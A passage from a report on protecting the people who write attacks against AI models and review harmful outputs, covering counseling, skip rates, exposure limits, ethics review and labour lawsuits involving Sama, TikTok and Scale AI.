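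All 67 people surveyed by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, but only 48 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. Respondents rated its usefulness 3.9 out of 5, the same as keeping a journal and slightly below disconnecting from work (4.1). One interviewee found group therapy valuable, while another thought therapy at work was a waste because it excluded problems from outside work. A third interviewee said the well-being sessions weren't open to vendors' staff.

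Crowdworkers are usually worse off than any of these people. Kirk and colleagues concede that counseling may cost more than an ordinary research lab can afford, and suggest university services or free public resources instead. A Mechanical Turk worker is unlikely to have access to the university's services, so the requester would have to pay for a few counseling sessions or offer only links to free resources.

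Ganguli and colleagues adapted their well-being survey from two standard mood questionnaires, but a reviewer could read 100 conversations before being asked how they felt. One question at the end of each task would detect distress sooner, and a longer survey a week later could ask about sleep and unwanted memories. Surveys protect workers only if someone reads the answers quickly and can reduce the workload of anyone who is struggling.

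### When protection costs data

Safeguards that let workers avoid certain topics can leave gaps in the data. The workers who attacked Anthropic's models seldom chose subjects such as self-harm and terrorism, but the data can't show whether they avoided these subjects or didn't think of them. Assigning topics is the usual way to fill such gaps, but it removes the choice that protects workers.

A requester can instead list the neglected topics, describe each one plainly, and ask for volunteers at the usual hourly rate, so that extra pay doesn't push anyone past their limits. If nobody volunteers, the requester has learned that crowd workers are the wrong source for that material.

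A total cap on hours removes a project's best attackers, who are often the people who do the most, while a weekly cap only slows them down. At five hours a week, one of Anthropic's prolific attackers would have needed about 12 weeks to do the roughly 62 hours of work estimated earlier. A project with a deadline would have to recruit more people, and a worker who relied on the income would need other work to replace it, some of which could be on harmless examples.

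Rotating workers between topics has a similar drawback because it can interrupt their learning. Vidgen and colleagues noticed that their annotators became more skilled and wrote more adversarial entries as the project went on. Someone who changes topic every hour may never get beyond the obvious attacks. Staying with one topic for a week and spending part of each day on harmless work would disrupt learning less.

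The skip button causes a less visible problem by biasing the measured success rate of attacks. Reviewers are more likely to skip an attack when the preview shows a vile reply, and a vile reply means the attack worked. Suppose a collection contains 100 severe attacks, 60 of which succeeded, and reviewers skip 30. If they skip at random, the success rate among the rest will still be about 60 percent. But if 28 of the 30 skipped attacks were successes, reviewers would see 32 successes in 70 attacks, and the measured rate would fall to 46 percent, making the assistant look safer than it is.

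Giving each skipped attack to another reviewer fixes most of this. If every reviewer independently skips 30 percent of severe attacks, getting three ratings for each attack takes an average of 3/0.7, or about 4.3, previews. This adds little work, but reviewers who agree to read an attack may judge it differently from those who skip it. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. If the people most troubled by an attack always skip it, its ratings will come from people who find it less disturbing. Recording every skip, without asking for a reason, at least lets the requester see where this might be happening.

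Reassigning skipped items also concentrates exposure among the reviewers who don't skip. One hundred severe attacks with three ratings each require 300 readings, or 20 per reviewer if 15 reviewers share them equally. If ten reviewers skip all of these attacks, the other five must do 60 readings each.

Choosing who reviews hate speech involves a similar conflict. Earlier evidence favored reviewers from the targeted group because they noticed more of it, but they're also the people it attacks. A red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted a diverse team for this reason, and worried about the long-term effect of repeatedly reading offensive material about oneself. A project can use reviewers from the targeted group for disputed cases and let others handle plainly hateful messages.

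### Specialists and automated attackers

For the worst material, the main alternative to the crowd is a small specialist team. Its members can have training, steady pay, regular check-ins and a counselor who knows the work. They can also better judge whether a dangerous answer is correct. Kirk and colleagues say that child abuse and terrorism material probably needs safeguards beyond their own guidelines, so it is a poor fit for casual workers. But a specialist team spreads roughly the same total exposure over fewer people, so the requester has to watch each person's hours more closely.

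Software can write the attacks, which spares people the part of the job most likely to cause guilt. It can also score the replies, but someone still has to check the scores, which may mean reading what the model produced. Pendse and colleagues warn that automation could leave people with the rarest and most disturbing cases, because software handles those badly.

Automation can greatly increase a reviewer's exposure to severe conversations, even if fewer conversations need review overall. Suppose 10 of every 100 conversations are severe, and software handles 90 percent of the mild ones. That leaves 10 severe conversations and 9 mild ones, so a reviewer who still reads 100 a day now sees about 53 severe conversations instead of 10. This increase would not show up under a limit on hours or conversations. Requesters who automate reviews should count severe items separately and lower the daily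 quota.

They can also show less of each conversation. If specialists handle the replies in which the assistant tries to help, as suggested earlier, ordinary reviewers can stop reading as soon as they see whether the assistant refused. Someone still needs to read a random sample of the apparent refusals in full, because an assistant may object and then answer anyway.

### Signs that safeguards are failing

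Skip rates are the easiest thing to monitor. If nobody ever skips, especially when the material is severe, workers may believe that skipping will count against them. A sudden rise in one person's skips suggests that something has changed for them. The right response is to privately offer them other work, because a warning about productivity would teach everyone to stop skipping.

A drop in survey responses is hard to interpret, because workers may be bored with the survey or they may be struggling. Kirk and colleagues recommend both anonymous and individual ways to give feedback, and a requester who hears complaints only through the anonymous route should ask why. Workers who leave early should get a short, paid exit survey, because later surveys will miss them.

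Pendse and colleagues borrow a checklist from war photographers that covers signs of stress in behavior, emotions, doubts about the purpose of the work, and physical symptoms. Each person writes down in advance how stress usually affects them, such as drinking more, crying easily or sleeping badly. This is more practical for a team with daily meetings than for strangers on a platform, though a requester could include it in the paid training and let workers keep their answers private.

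Reviewers can also become hardened to harmful content, and one worker told Zhang and colleagues that this could cloud their judgment. To check for this, a requester can have reviewers rate the same few conversations at the start and again a month later. If their average severity rating falls from 3.0 to 2.4 while new reviewers still average 3.0, the experienced reviewers have probably become less sensitive. They may need time away from the material, and someone else should recheck a sample of their recent ratings.

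## Contracts, ethics review and legal duties

An AI laboratory that wants adversarial data often hires a vendor, which finds workers through an online platform. The laboratory decides what workers should write, the vendor decides how to recruit, pay and support them, and the platform decides who gets each task. One company may be both vendor and platform. When the work harms someone, each party can argue that another was responsible.

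### Laboratory, vendor and platform

The best-known dispute of this kind involves workers who labeled harmful text rather than writing attacks. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya labeled passages about violence, hate and sexual abuse for a toxicity filter. The workers earned less than $2 an hour after tax.

The four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them and that counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists, alone or in groups, at any time. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty. Workers described targets of 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. At 250 passages, a worker has about two minutes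 for each, compared with almost eight minutes at 70.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament in July 2023 to investigate, but no known ruling or official finding has settled whose account is right. The dispute arose even though Sama employed these workers. A laboratory that leaves support to a vendor can at least ask every month how many workers used counseling and how many refused a task, without asking for names.

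Courts can hold a client responsible as well as its vendor, though the client may be able to move the work. In March 2023, a Kenyan judge temporarily blocked the dismissal of 260 Facebook content moderators and also barred Meta from giving their work to another contractor, according to Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, which summarizes an essay in Rest of World. Meta moved the work to West Africa while the moderators continued their case.

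A vendor's contract can also protect its client. Ashley Velez, who moderated TikTok videos, had signed an arbitration agreement with the contractor Telus, and TikTok relied on it when she sued over psychological harm. Courthouse News reported that the judge rejected TikTok's argument that an arbitrator had to decide whether the agreement covered TikTok. But he still found the arbitration terms binding and dismissed her claims without prejudice, according to *Class Action*, an online summary of the case. Her co-plaintiff, Reece Young, settled with TikTok in August 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025). Their claims concern moderation, but someone hired to write attacks could sign the same kind of agreement.

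Doing the work in-house makes it clearer who is responsible. However, Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees who red team for their own company may not be able to refuse the assignment, though they usually have job security. Nondisclosure agreements can also stop them from raising concerns in public.

### When an attacker is a research subject

A university's ethics board may review the work before it starts. In the United States, these boards apply the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations for institutions that accept federal money or have agreed to follow the rule. Under these regulations, a person is a human subject if researchers obtain information about them by interacting with them and then use or analyze it, or if researchers use private information that identifies them.

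Whether people who write attacks are human subjects therefore depends largely on whether the information collected is "about" them. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, distinguish such information from information that merely comes from a worker. A researcher who writes training examples isn't experimenting on herself, so a crowdworker who does the same job is better seen as extra help for the research team.

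By this reasoning, the workers who provoked chatbots for Xu and colleagues may not have been human subjects, because the researchers wanted to learn about chatbots. But the researchers also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language, and someone could use those labels to infer which workers were good at which kind of abuse. Their regression on workers' experience also looks like an analysis of the workers themselves. An experiment that randomly assigned instructions or payment rules to attackers would clearly be research on human subjects.

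Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole in ethics review. One team can collect attacks and release them with anonymous worker identifiers, and another team can then use the data to study the workers. Review might not be required for either project, although it would be if a single team did both. Kaushik and colleagues propose requiring review when researchers plan to release such data, and having review boards consider related projects together.

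Boards apply the rule differently. Whittier College's guidance suggests that interviews about things or policies may not count as human subjects research, while Loyola University's includes almost any published study that involves interacting with people. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board confirmed that building crowdsourced language datasets, including experiments on collection methods, was exempt from its oversight. That exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument that experiments on workers are clearly human subjects research.

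Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, examined 703 papers that used crowdworkers, published at three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 mentioned approval or exemption by an ethics review board, while 122 discussed payment. Some of the other researchers may have had approval without reporting it. Shmueli and colleagues argue that a fair wage doesn't settle the ethical questions, contrary to what they describe as a common belief.

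A worker on a good wage can still be upset by the material or reveal something private. Mechanical Turk's worker IDs appear elsewhere on Amazon, so a search for one can lead to a person's product reviews and then to their name. Scoring points may encourage compulsive work, and some workers are too poor to turn down a task easily. Researchers can't declare their own project exempt from review, because the ethics board makes that decision.

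Shmueli and colleagues consider psychological harm less likely when people write text than when they label or evaluate it, but their example of writing is a story about an upsetting picture. A worker who writes attacks has to invent the upsetting content, so this ranking shouldn't reassure anyone collecting attacks. Shmueli and colleagues do rate writing as the riskiest kind of task for revealing sensitive information about the worker.

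One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to take part. The regulations define these as brief and harmless, and researchers must have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. Asking people to provoke hate speech doesn't seem to qualify. Shmueli and colleagues note that toxic material may pose more than "minimal risk," the level of risk in daily life or routine tests, which would rule out a faster review.

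Companies can usually avoid formal ethics review. Anthropic's researchers relied on informal interviews about worker safety and personally reviewed a sample of the attacks before releasing the dataset. They consulted academics and people at three other companies about the release, but wrote that they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. Informal review can be quicker than review by a university board and can draw on more relevant experience. But the people doing the review also want the data, and nobody outside the project can stop it.

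Kaushik and colleagues would classify only some crowdworkers as research subjects and leave the rest to employment and workplace safety rules, but many of those rules don't cover freelancers.

### What a freelancer lacks

Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* lists what California employers owe employees but not independent contractors: minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, prompt payment, and reimbursement of expenses. The firm represents workers suing AI companies, but the list isn't controversial. Employees also get paid sick leave and workers' compensation, which covers treatment and lost wages without requiring proof that the employer was careless. But a psychiatric injury usually qualifies only if work was the main cause and the person had worked for the employer for at least six months. Someone who spent three hours attacking a chatbot would probably not be compensated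 for one, even as an employee.

Contractors can sue for negligence, while employees covered by workers' compensation usually can't sue their employer for it. But contractors have to prove that the company owed them a duty, failed to meet it and caused the harm. That's difficult for someone who worked alone on several platforms and has no medical record from before the job.

California uses the ABC test to decide who is an employee. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. A vendor that sells training data would struggle to prove the second condition, because writing attacks for that data is its usual business. It is less clear how the test applies to a laboratory that buys the data, because the laboratory may say it never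 hired the worker.

Contractors can refuse a task in principle, but the platform may then offer them less work. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that the terms of Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, allow it to delay payments during an investigation and close an account immediately, without notice, for any reason. Under such terms, a promise that workers may skip upsetting tasks gives them little protection unless the contract also safeguards their ratings and access to later work.

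Contractors have sued in several American courts, so *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on language models, goes too far when it says crowdworkers have no channel for redress if an employer mistreats them. But those suits have been slow and have brought few clear answers.

### The disputes with Scale AI

Six contractors sued Scale AI, Outlier and a related company, Smart Ecosystem, in federal court in California on January 17, 2025. Of these disputes, their case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, involves the work closest to paid attack writing. According to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, one plaintiff said she had to find an image for the category "Sex Related Crimes" and write questions about it for an AI model. She chose a picture of a woman tied with rope and had to ask how to hurt the woman. She also labeled other prompts and images as safe or unsafe. Other plaintiffs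 described answering violent or suicidal prompts, which is neither writing attacks nor moderating content.

The plaintiffs alleged that the work caused nightmares, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. They said that nobody had warned them during hiring, and that the companies ignored requests for promised therapy and retaliated against people who complained. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, a 2025 analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, lists the legal claims as negligence and violations of California's unfair competition law. It also describes allegations of moral injury and "institutional betrayal," an employer's failure to prevent or respond properly to distressing conditions.

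Scale AI disputed the suit. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said some safety projects involved sensitive content but that the company didn't take on projects that might include child sexual abuse material, according to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*. Daboom's *Цена прогресса*, a Russian summary of a report in The Register, also quotes him as saying that the company warned workers, let them drop tasks at any time and offered psychological support. Records of warnings, skipped tasks and counseling sessions could show whether the company did these things. The case was still pending when Epstein Becker Green wrote about it, and no known ruling or settlement has resolved the psychological claims.

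In a separate wage case, filed in December 2024, Steve McKinney alleged that Scale AI had misclassified and underpaid its workers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that he also accused the company of giving people too little time to draft safe responses about self-harm and violence. The case is not over, but Scale AI and the other defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle it, while denying that they broke the law. The settlement covers people who did the work while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by King & Siegel, a firm that represents employees.

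Lawyers may take up to about $4.2 million of that, leaving about $8.3 million before other costs. The court scheduled a final hearing for October 30, 2026, but the judge had not ruled as of November 17, Infobae reports. Even if the judge approves the settlement, no court will have decided whether the workers were employees. The settlement also doesn't show that the work harmed anyone psychologically.

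Federal enforcement hasn't settled the question either. In May 2025, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into possible wage-law violations by Scale AI and two contracting firms, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. Professional qualifications don't guarantee employee status. A pending Texas suit accuses another company, Mercor, of misclassifying doctors, lawyers and engineers who train AI.

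On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints over alleged worker surveillance, asking regulators in Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands to fine Scale AI. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* describes allegations that Scale AI's Outlier platform used up to 19 trackers and recorded keystrokes and mouse movements. A researcher who had interviewed workers said that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even someone who worked 12 of those hours would have less than four minutes per task. If the tasks involved abusive content, the bonus would reward workers for skipping breaks.

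Scale AI called the claims unfounded the next day. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says that it disclosed its practices and that workers consented and choose to turn on the tool that records screen activity. The complaints are too recent for regulators to have decided them.

### The European directive and industry guidance

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gave member states until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. It covers online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides, if someone does the work in the EU and the platform uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. If the facts show that the platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. National rules determine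 how this presumption works in practice.

Some of the directive's protections also apply to people who remain self-employed. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the worker can ask for reasons and a review. This would limit terms that let a platform close an account without explanation. The directive also bans automated systems from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. A requester who surveys attackers about distress should therefore keep the answers out of any software that monitors workers or assigns tasks.

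The directive's safety duties are narrower and apply only to workers who count as employees. Platforms must assess the psychological and social risks that their automated systems pose to these workers, but the directive doesn't limit exposure to toxic text or require counseling or a paid right to skip tasks. It doesn't protect a labeler in Kenya or an attacker in the United States, and a laboratory that only buys the finished data may not count as a platform.

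Industry guidance can apply across borders, but it's voluntary. In 2022 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other groups, published guidelines for buying data work. They recommend paying at least a local living wage, running a pilot, choosing suitable workers, giving tested instructions and keeping communication open. A pilot could reveal that a task is more upsetting than its designers expected. But none of the recommendations is specific to people who write abuse, and workers can't enforce them. Cook reports that AI companies and outsourcing firms agreed that pay should improve at a 2024 meeting organized by the Partnership on AI and the labor research project Fairwork. No workers were present for the discussion of representation.

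A laboratory can fill some of these gaps in its contract with the vendor. The contract can require pay for skipped tasks, forbid skips from affecting workers' ratings, and specify who pays for counseling and for how long after the project ends. It should also give workers the right to enforce those terms, because they usually aren't parties to the contract.
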